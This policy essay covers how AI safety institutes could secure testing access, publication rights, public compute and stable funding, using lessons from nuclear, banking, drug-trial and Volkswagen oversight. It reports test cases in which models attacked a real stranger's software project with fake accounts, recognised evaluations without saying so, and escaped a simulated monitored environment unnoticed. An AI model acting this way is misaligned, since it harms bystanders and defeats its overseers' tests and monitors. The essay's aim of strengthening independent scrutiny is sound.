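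The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting resident inspectors to plants in the late 1970s, but Three Mile Island had none when the accident began on 28 March 1979. The commission's first team arrived about six hours later. The commission then extended the scheme to every plant so that it would have its own people on site in an emergency. Similarly, a resident tester with a desk and a login at an AI developer could read incident reports as engineers filed them and see models that the company was using only internally.

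There is good evidence that examination changes how banks behave. In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff didn't follow. The office did far fewer examinations until it had hired replacements. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) that the associations in those states took more risks while supervision was reduced, and that more of them later failed. The oil price collapse of 1986 probably explains some of the failures, but much of the risky lending came before it.

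The examiners' legal rights had not changed during those years, but the region lacked the people to use them. An AI institute with a strong access law and 20 overworked testers would be in much the same position.

Full access didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001, after cracks appeared in similar reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked Davis-Besse and plants like it to inspect the tops of their reactor vessels by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency accepted a compromise and let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water.

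The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's losses had strongly influenced the delay. The agency had, in effect, waited for absolute proof of danger, although its standard was reasonable assurance of safety. The owner had also misled the agency about earlier inspections, and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. But rust-coloured deposits had been visible on the vessel during a shutdown in 2000, and NRC staff at the plant did not understand what they meant. The agency had inspectors at the plant, a right to its records and the power to shut it down.

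Examiners understood what they saw at Washington Mutual, which in September 2008 became the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate investigation found that the Office of Thrift Supervision had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years but rarely forced it to fix them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors later showed a similar reluctance to force changes.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a second regulator that would have to protect the bank's depositors if the bank failed, asked to put more of its examiners on site and to review loan files. The Office of Thrift Supervision resisted. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank posed a heightened risk before examining it, but the FDIC needed the bank's files to show that. The agencies rewrote the agreement in 2010 to give the FDIC easier access.

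Article 92 of the EU AI Act has a milder version of the same problem, because the AI Office can test whether a developer is complying only if the documents it has demanded are insufficient. If the office accepted misleading documents as sufficient, it would have no reason to test. Its separate power to test for systemic risk avoids this, if officials are willing to use it before they have proof. A British law could avoid the problem altogether by letting the institute test a few models each year without giving a reason.

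## A legal right to publish findings

An institute with full access to a model may find a serious fault and still be unable to tell the public. CAISI's testers have been in roughly that position since June 2026, when the administration stopped them from publishing their assessments. A right to publish therefore has to bind ministers as well as developers.

### How a finding gets stopped or softened

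The crudest way to block publication is a contract that gives the funder a veto. By 1990 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, had found that three cheaper thyroid drugs worked as well as the market leader, Synthroid. Synthroid's maker had paid for the study, and the contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. She withdrew her paper in January 1995, just before a journal was due to print it, because the company threatened to sue. The paper came out in April 1997.

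A long comment period can do much the same damage as a refusal. If a developer takes four months to review a draft, the report may describe a model that many customers have already replaced. Testers also have difficulty disputing claims of commercial secrecy, because the developer knows better than they do what would help a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company considers too sensitive to publish.

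Ministers can delay publication by not answering requests for clearance. In October 2019 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference in Britain, which it could not publish without his clearance. He cleared it after the December election, but the committee then had to wait for new members, so the report did not appear until July 2020.

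An institute may also hold back a finding without anyone asking, for fear of losing access to the next model.

Little is publicly known about publication rights in the agreements between institutes and developers. Britain's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are short statements of intent with no legal force, and they set no terms for publishing test results. NIST announced its 2024 agreements without releasing the text. One of the few terms that UK AISI has disclosed, from its work with Anthropic on the Mythos 5 incident, covers access to evidence rather than publication. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group got redacted copies.

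### What METR tells its readers

METR, the non-profit tester, is more open about its terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where noted.

In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, one from before Anthropic planned changes to the report and one from after, with a list of the differences. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Readers could check whether the criticism had softened between the two versions, which they cannot do with most institutes' reports.

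Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had a right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

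Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, someone who read only the public version would not have known that they were too optimistic about the monitoring.

By November the terms had changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) records that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Under these terms, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

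*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows why such a note is needed. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR worked out from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to a factor of 2.

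### Unwelcome findings that UK AISI has published

UK AISI's publication record is better than its lack of legal protection might suggest. Its security team noticed odd data transfers on 28 July 2026, and the institute published its *Incident Report* a week later. The report covered the ten runs, out of 122, that affected outsiders, nine with Mythos 5 and one with another model. The institute itself had given the models internet access, so the report embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic.

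The October follow-up was more critical of the model. In its worst run, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger into accepting it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that run in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when the researchers asked it separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. They then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

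AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the shorter public account, links to Anthropic's analysis. The institute is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

Another report is probably better evidence of independence. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its publications, the institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Four days earlier, Politico had revealed that the White House wanted new models kept from the institute, so testers worried about getting their access back had an obvious reason to delay the report by a few weeks.

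After a joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, no title or summary on the same list presents an evaluation of a named developer's model until November 2025. Raconteur, a British business magazine, counted only two detailed evaluations from the institute, although the institute had tested 22 models under anonymous labels and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The public can learn about the risks of AI in general from anonymous results, but customers can't tell which company's models to avoid. The institute may have preferred to report through developers' system cards in that period, or it may have been cautious. Outsiders can't tell which, because the institute had no duty to publish or to explain why it hadn't.

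On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. Their four-page letter was published a day later, which shows that blunt private advice from officials can quickly become public. But the letter helped Burnham's case for an international agreement on AI, and a prime minister who was trying to attract a new data centre could have kept it private.

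### Drug trials and the contracts behind them

Medical researchers have dealt with sponsors' control of results for much longer. Michelle Mello and colleagues, in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005), surveyed the officials who negotiate trial contracts at American medical schools, and 107 of the 122 schools took part. More than 85% of the officials said they would refuse a clause that let the sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it.

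They were much less strict about subtler kinds of control. Half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses, and 41% would let it bar researchers from sharing the data with others after the trial. A contract could therefore protect a researcher's right to publish and still let the company write the paper. An AI institute would be in a similar position if it avoided a developer veto but let the developer write up the results in the developer's own system card.

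The survey recorded what officials said they would accept, while *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 trial protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review the manuscript. That figure overstates the number of vetoes because it includes protocols that gave the company only a right to comment, which is much weaker. It also doesn't show how many results companies actually blocked.

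The researchers matched 268 published trials to the agreements in their protocols, and 197 of the articles did not mention the agreement. In 25 cases the authors' statements suggested that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols contained restrictions. Readers of an institute's report therefore need to see the publication terms, not just an assurance that the testers were independent.

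Even a legal duty to publish achieves little if nobody enforces it. A 2007 American law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post results within a year of finishing, and the government can fine them more than $10,000 a day if they don't. In a 2020 study, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% overall, and the government had not yet fined anyone.

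### Publishing what bank examiners find

Banks in the United States may not reveal what their examiners tell them, including the examiners' ratings. Regulators fear that a bad rating would start a run, and they think bankers speak more freely in private. In 2009, during the financial crisis, regulators made a large exception.

The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how much the 19 largest American banking companies would lose in a deep recession, and published each company's results on 7 May. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. By November, nine of them had raised enough without new government money. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed more from the Treasury.

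In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), New York Fed economists Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino measured how bank share prices reacted to stress test results. Investors had mostly worked out which banks would be short of capital but not by how much, and shares in banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse. AI customers may be in a similar position, since most have heard that people can get round a model's safeguards but few know whether it takes ten minutes or ten weeks. If an institute published only "some vulnerabilities found", customers still wouldn't know how long it takes.

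The banks also had a chance to dispute their results before publication. The Wall Street Journal reported that regulators had first put Citigroup's shortfall at about $35 billion, but regulators published only the final figure of $5.5 billion. Part of the reduction was legitimate, because regulators agreed to count capital that Citigroup was already raising.

The 2009 results did not cause a panic, partly because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it, and partly because the results looked honest. By contrast, European regulators published results for 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Publishing the results of such a lenient test probably did more harm than withholding them would have.

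Secrecy can keep the public from learning what examiners have found, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank collapsed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with examination letters that would normally have stayed secret. In late 2021, examiners had found serious weaknesses in the bank's planning for a cash shortage, and in August 2022 they had rated its governance deficient. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr concluded that supervisors had been slow to recognize the dangers and to make the bank fix the ones they recognized.

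Earlier publication might have pushed the bank's managers to act, or it might only have started the run sooner. The risk of a run is the best argument for secrecy in banking, but that argument applies poorly to AI. A customer who reads about a fault in a model can switch to another model without making the fault worse for others. Attackers can read the report too, but the institute can deal with that by withholding details for a while.

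### A guarantee in six clauses

These cases suggest what a publication law would need. The periods below are only suggestions, and legislators could reasonably choose others.

1. The institute must publish a report on every model it tests, within 30 days of the model's release or of the last test, whichever is later.
2. The developer gets ten working days to correct factual errors. If it doesn't reply in time, the institute publishes. If the institute rejects a correction, the developer can have its comment printed with the report.
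3. The institute may remove only details that would materially help an attacker, genuine trade secrets and classified information. Embarrassment and lost sales are not grounds, and nobody may remove the overall conclusion.
4. A named official at the institute decides on each removal. A developer that disagrees has to go to court. A minister may intervene only on national security grounds, in writing, within the same ten days, and must send a copy to a parliamentary committee.
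5. Each report states how much the institute removed, on which ground and at whose request, and whether the missing material made the testers more or less worried.
6. The institute keeps the full version and publishes it after two years, except for passages that the named official decides, again in writing, are still dangerous.

It matters that the first clause applies to every model, because if the duty covered only "significant" findings, an institute reluctant to publish could decide that a finding wasn't significant. The clause doesn't cover models that a developer uses internally and never releases. Legislators could close this gap by starting the 30 days after, say, six months of internal use.

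The second clause has a precedent in aviation. Under international rules, countries with a stake in an air accident get 60 days to comment on the draft report, and they can have their comments attached if the investigators don't accept them. Sixty days would be too long for AI, where a model may have a successor within months.

The fourth and fifth clauses are the main limits on ministers. A minister could still block a passage, but not by leaving the draft unread, and the public would know that the minister had blocked it. British law already has a weaker version of this disclosure rule, which requires the Intelligence and Security Committee to state in its reports whether it has left anything out at the prime minister's insistence.

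No publication clause can fully overcome an institute's own caution. Testers can still write dull summaries or avoid tests that might produce bad news. Filing the test plan with an outside auditor in advance would help prevent them from avoiding those tests.

### How far current laws and bills go

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and anyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code, and to protect inspections and national security. The article borrows some exceptions from EU trade secrets law, which allows disclosure to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, but it sets no duty or deadline for telling the public what an evaluation found. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers capable of systemic risk, but it could test one of them, find a fault and settle the matter with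 the developer without publishing the finding.

Members of the public can ask for documents under the EU's general access law. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. That puts the burden on an outsider who may not know the document exists.

In the United States, H.R. 9363 would allow but not require CAISI's director to publish assessments. California's 2025 law on frontier AI comes closer to the fifth clause. It requires developers to publish certain safety documents, which they may redact to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The rule covers what developers write about themselves, so a legislature would have to extend it to what testers write.

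Nothing in the published purpose of the British clause on AI and cybersecurity obliges anyone to publish a test result.

### Dangerous detail and lost candour

Some findings should stay secret for a time, such as a working way to bypass a model's safeguards. Software security researchers handle this by setting a deadline for publication. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, tells the maker privately and normally publishes after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. The average time makers took to fix these flaws fell from about 80 days for those reported in 2018 to 52 days for those reported in 2021, probably in part because of the deadline. In 2025, UK AISI examined how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards.

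The approach doesn't work for every danger. If a model can give real help with a biological weapon, there may be no fix that makes the details safe to publish in 90 days, or ever. The institute could still publish the level of risk and the reasons for withholding the rest, and show the evidence to cleared experts.

But if institutes redact too much, outsiders have to take their judgment on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for that. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a developer may have trained its model to do well on the tests. Other scientists therefore need to see the evidence to find mistakes. AI testers are far from having the broad agreement on methods that lets accountants publish a one-page audit opinion.

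Developers may also become less open if anything they mention could end up in a report. American nuclear operators did seem to speak more freely to inspectors who kept their ratings confidential. Air accident investigators handle this by publishing their findings but normally keeping witness statements and cockpit recordings private, apart from the parts they need to explain the accident. An AI institute could likewise promise confidentiality for what an engineer volunteers, while always remaining free to publish its own test results.

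Anthropic's dealings with METR are some evidence that an evaluator can publish its findings without losing access. In the same month that Anthropic announced terms under which METR would publish its results, it gave six METR staff access to its internal tools. The company kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also chose its evaluator and can end the arrangement, so the case can't show how a developer would treat an institute that had a legal right to publish and that it couldn't dismiss.

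## Publicly owned compute for testing

An institute could have a legal right to test a model and publish the results but still have to run its tests on someone else's machines, usually those of the developer or of a cloud company that rents servers to the developer and sometimes owns part of it. Several governments have built public supercomputers that could run some of these tests. However, an institute could not run most leading models on them, because the developers keep the weights.

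### What testers need computers for

Safety institutes most obviously need compute to run the model under test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether four models would sabotage AI safety research, with each model playing a research assistant inside an AI company.

The test environment also needs computing power. It may contain simulated networks for the model to attack, or a second model that simulates the people and tools the first interacts with. In this study the second model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done best in early trials. Anthropic also made three of the four models under test, so this British government test depended on the company in two ways. The researchers found no sabotage, and nothing in the study suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was lenient towards other Claude models. For one comparison, the researchers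 also had to use the released version of Claude Opus 4.5 instead of the pre-release one, "due to availability issues".

Testers sometimes train their own models for comparison. UK AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to see how easily someone could corrupt a model's training data, and they found that a few hundred documents were enough, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*.

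They may also want to analyse a model's weights, for instance by recording the numbers that pass through the model as it works and looking for patterns that accompany deception. An ordinary customer account doesn't allow this.

| Part of the work | What a public machine can take over | What still depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model under test | All of it, if the weights are open or the developer shares them | All of it, if the model is closed |
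| Running the test environment | Simulated networks and files, and an open model to play the user | Any closed model that testers choose as examiner or marker |
| Training comparison models | Nearly all of it | The developer's own training data and unfinished versions of its model |
| Analysing weights | All of it, once the institute has them | The weights |

Public compute already gives testers full independence with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In September 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on cloud servers that CAISI controlled, so DeepSeek could not watch or stop the tests.

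Open models also give some idea of what closed ones can do. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This lag helps an institute estimate how soon an ability will be available to everyone. Testing open models doesn't show whether a new closed model's safeguards work, because each developer builds its own.

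### Who owns the clouds

The three largest cloud companies have all invested in the developers that institutes test. By the end of 2024, Amazon had pledged a total of $8 billion to Anthropic, to be paid in stages, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025, and a month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings, and it also owns Google DeepMind.

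Little is public about where the institutes run their tests. UK AISI keeps a copy of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) on Amazon's storage service, but that doesn't show whose machines ran the tests. An institute that rented computers from Amazon, or from another cloud company with a financial interest in AI developers, would be paying a company that could lose money from an unfavorable report.

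A cloud company could use that position in four ways, and the evidence for each is uneven.

A cloud provider could raise the prices it charges an institute. Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British cloud market, and that customers had difficulty switching. No institute has reported a price rise aimed at it. Gifts may be a more likely problem. METR has disclosed that developers gave it free access and computing credits.

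It could give the institute the lowest priority when chips are scarce. The missing version of Opus 4.5 is the closest public example. But the researchers gave no further explanation, and Anthropic may have retired the preview once the finished model was out.

A developer whose computers run an institute's tests could see the questions. With a closed model this is unavoidable, because the developer's machines have to process a question to answer it. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, but the institute can't easily check whether the developer complies. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI admitted that OpenAI, which had paid for Epoch's private benchmark FrontierMath, could see most of the problems and answers. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and there is no evidence that it broke that promise.

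Finally, the cloud provider could withdraw the service. The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs Isambard-AI, told a University of Bristol podcast that publicly owned compute became a necessity once foreign access to major commercial models was switched off without warning. Both cases involved the American government, and no cloud company is known to have cut off an institute over an unfavorable report.

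### What a large test costs

Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an institute sets a model 1,000 long tasks and runs each one ten times, since the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a run takes 2 million tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the bill is:

1,000 × 10 × 2 × $10 = $200,000

Developers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered to selected organisations in April 2026, cost five times as much. The table assumes that the model reads 1.8 million tokens and writes 0.2 million in each run, and that a pound is worth $1.30.

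| Price per million tokens | One run | All 10,000 runs | Share of UK AISI's £66 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for every token | $20 | $200,000 | 0.2% |
| $5 read, $25 written (Opus 4.5) | $14 | $140,000 | 0.2% |
| $25 read, $125 written (Mythos Preview) | $70 | $700,000 | 0.8% |

UK AISI can afford any of these. CAISI has roughly a sixth as much money, and the most expensive option would take about 5% of its annual budget.

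Testing twenty models a year on many subjects, with ten sets of tasks this size for each model, would cost about £31 million at the flat price and £108 million at Mythos Preview's prices. The higher figure is far more than UK AISI's whole budget. Actual costs should be lower, since most test tasks are much shorter and developers give discounts for text that a model has already read. But an institute that wanted to test this thoroughly would probably have to ask developers to waive their charges, and those that agreed would be paying for much of their own examination.

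### How much public compute exists

Isambard-AI, which the British government switched on in Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips worth about £25,000 each. It is easily large enough for this kind of testing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights alone need 11 chips, and 16 would leave memory for running the model. At 16 chips per copy, the whole machine could hold 340 copies.

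If 16 chips could process 20,000 tokens a second across many runs at once, the 20 billion tokens in the example would take about 12 days. With 256 chips, or 5% of Isambard-AI, they would take less than a day. Actual speed varies a lot between models, but the machine wouldn't be the bottleneck.

The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public compute, though it doesn't say how many chips this includes or how long it waits to use them. Britain's total AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) between 2024 and 2025, and the UK government wants 420 by 2030. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), ministers have also set aside up to £250 million for cloud capacity. If they spend it with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, part of the public compute will run on the private servers it was meant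 to replace.

UK AISI's priority access to Isambard-AI matters because nearly 4,000 people have used the machine and every call for access has been oversubscribed. But that priority depends on a government decision, and ministers also want the machine to help the economy grow. A minister annoyed by UK AISI could give its computing time to someone else.

The United States has a weaker public option for testers. Its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, with companies donating part of the computing power. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed. A testing body that relied on this pool would be using resources from the companies it tested. A House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (BillTrack50, 2026), would put both the resource and CAISI into law, but it has been in committee since April.

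The largest of these machines is JUPITER, in Germany, which has about 24,000 of the same kind of Nvidia chip as Isambard-AI. The European Commission helped pay for it, so the EU AI Office should be well placed to use it. But most users apply for time on Europe's public machines in competitive rounds, which suit planned research better than a test that has to begin the day a developer hands over a model.

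A government that owns its compute still depends on suppliers. Nvidia, HPE, Dell and Intel helped the UK government deliver its machines, and Nvidia has agreed to invest billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Owning compute leaves a government less dependent on suppliers than renting it does, because Nvidia can't easily take back a chip it has sold.

None of this hardware helped UK AISI when Anthropic left it out of testing Mythos 5.1, as Jones reported. Isambard-AI had been running for over a year by then.

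### A room for weights and secret tests

An institute could test closed models on public machines in a facility that holds both the developer's weights and the institute's questions and prevents either side from copying the other's. The developer would bring the weights in encrypted form to a room with no outside network connection. The institute would load its questions separately. After the tests, both sides would watch the disks being wiped.

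The room would also need a strict limit on how much data can leave it. At a limit of 10 megabytes a day, stealing 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take about 270 years, while a day's scores and selected transcripts would easily fit. The developer should be allowed to check the size of the outgoing file but not to read it, because reading it would give the developer a new chance to dispute the findings.

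Some chips can protect a model further by decrypting it only inside protected memory and sending the developer a signed record of the software they are running before the developer releases the key. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge such records on several leading systems. The government would have physical access to its own machines, so a developer would have to trust the government or keep its own guard in the room.

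Developers can reasonably object that every extra copy of weights that cost billions to produce adds to the risk of theft by a foreign state. In 2024 the research organisation RAND judged that no developer could yet protect its weights against the most capable states. Moving a model can also take weeks of engineering, since some developers run their models on Google's or Amazon's chips and would have to adapt them to Nvidia's.

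They could also point to UK AISI's own lapse in July 2026, when models in its cyber tests attacked real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October. But the models got out over the internet, so a room without a network connection would have stopped them.

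OpenAI has already accepted something close to this arrangement. In January 2025 it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos that uses the same kind of chip as Isambard-AI. Its own government wanted the model for nuclear security research, and OpenAI might be far less willing to do the same for a foreign government looking for the model's faults.

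An institute would also have to check that the model it tested was the one the public gets. Britain had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which from 2010 let security-cleared staff in Banbury examine its source code. In 2018 the board overseeing that work reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the examiners couldn't confirm that the code they had read matched the software in British networks. AI testers could put the same few thousand questions to the test copy and the public service, and investigate if the answers differed by more than chance would explain.

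### How Volkswagen's cars passed the government's test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long owned the kind of testing equipment that AI institutes lack. At its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, cars run on rollers while instruments measure the exhaust. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds so that results are comparable across cars.

That also made the test easy to recognise. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that checked the speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. If the readings matched the official test, the car turned its pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

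Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem without a large laboratory. In 2013 they fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. The two Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator then retested the repaired cars. The government's equipment became useful once staff used tests other than the standard one, including running the cars on rollers with schedules that the software wasn't designed to recognize. The results still made no sense, and the regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015.

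The EPA's failure to catch Volkswagen sooner is harder to excuse because in 1998 it had settled with seven makers of truck engines whose software also behaved differently on the road than in tests. It then introduced road tests for trucks, but didn't make them routine for cars until after the scandal.

### Models that suspect a test

AI models can also tell that they are being tested, although their developers may never have intended it. AISI published the latest evidence on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

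A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. A cautious model might also wonder about tests while doing real work, and its behaviour in the test would then still be a fair guide. Anthropic's own figures are more worrying because they count only cases where its tools linked the suspicion to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, against 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

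Better equipment alone would not solve this. Souly and colleagues built a test environment so realistic that the best model could tell ordinary coding tasks in it from real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The models were still more likely to recognise the sabotage scenarios, because the task itself revealed that it was a test, much as the schedule of speeds did at Ann Arbor. A public supercomputer could make the problem worse if every test on it had the same file names and network addresses, because a model could learn to recognise them.

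Reading the model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it could identify evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. In the December results, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. A model that can do this could probably also recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

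The closest thing to a road test for AI is watching what models do in real use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that this is also getting harder, in some respects faster than they expected. They had models try to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

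An institute could also buy access to a model through ordinary customer accounts, so that its identity would not be obvious to the developer or the model. This needs no new law and little hardware, but it works only after the model is released.

Before release, testers need the model's weights, or a developer willing to run experiments on them. Apollo Research (2026), a British organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outsiders need this access to counter a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. Testers can then find the internal pattern that accompanies this suspicion, weaken it, and run the same task again. If the model behaves worse, the original result was too favourable. Testers can't be sure they have removed the suspicion entirely. Changing a model's internals may also alter its behaviour for unrelated reasons, so they would need to compare the result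 with the effects of equally large random changes.

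## Multi-year budgets and who pays

Experiments on a model's internals need skilled staff and months of preparation, so an institute that doesn't know next year's budget will struggle to plan them. It may also hesitate to publish a harsh report if someone who dislikes the report can cut the institute's funding soon afterwards. Who can cut the funding depends on which of four funding arrangements the government has chosen.

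| Source of money | Who can cut it | How fast | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The legislature, and the officials who draw up the request | Within a year, or at once if the government withholds money | Work that fits the government's current priorities |
| Multi-year settlement | The finance ministry and the ministry that holds the money | Every few years, or sooner if ministers can reallocate it | Good relations with that ministry, especially near the end of the period |
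| Levy on developers | A developer, if it can leave; otherwise the legislature | When a large payer leaves, or when legislators revise the fee | Leniency if payers can leave, and speed if they bargain over the terms |
| Fund outside the yearly budget | The legislature, by changing the law; the body's own head, by not drawing the money | Within months, once a government has the votes | Less attention to legislators, whether their complaints are fair or not |

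### Britain's four-year plan

The AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million, which it advertises as yearly funding alongside "long-term resourcing commitments". According to DSIT (2025), the technology department that housed the institute at the time, the plan for each of the next four years was £60 million, to maintain current operations. At 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about what £55 million bought in 2025/26, so the plan amounted to a real-terms cut of about a sixth by 2029/30.

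This is better than bargaining every year, but the budget isn't ring-fenced (formally reserved for one purpose). DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the freedom to take money from work that was not "delivering the outcomes expected". Ministers would judge which work that was, so a minister who disliked the institute's reports could cut its budget halfway through the period without breaking any promise.

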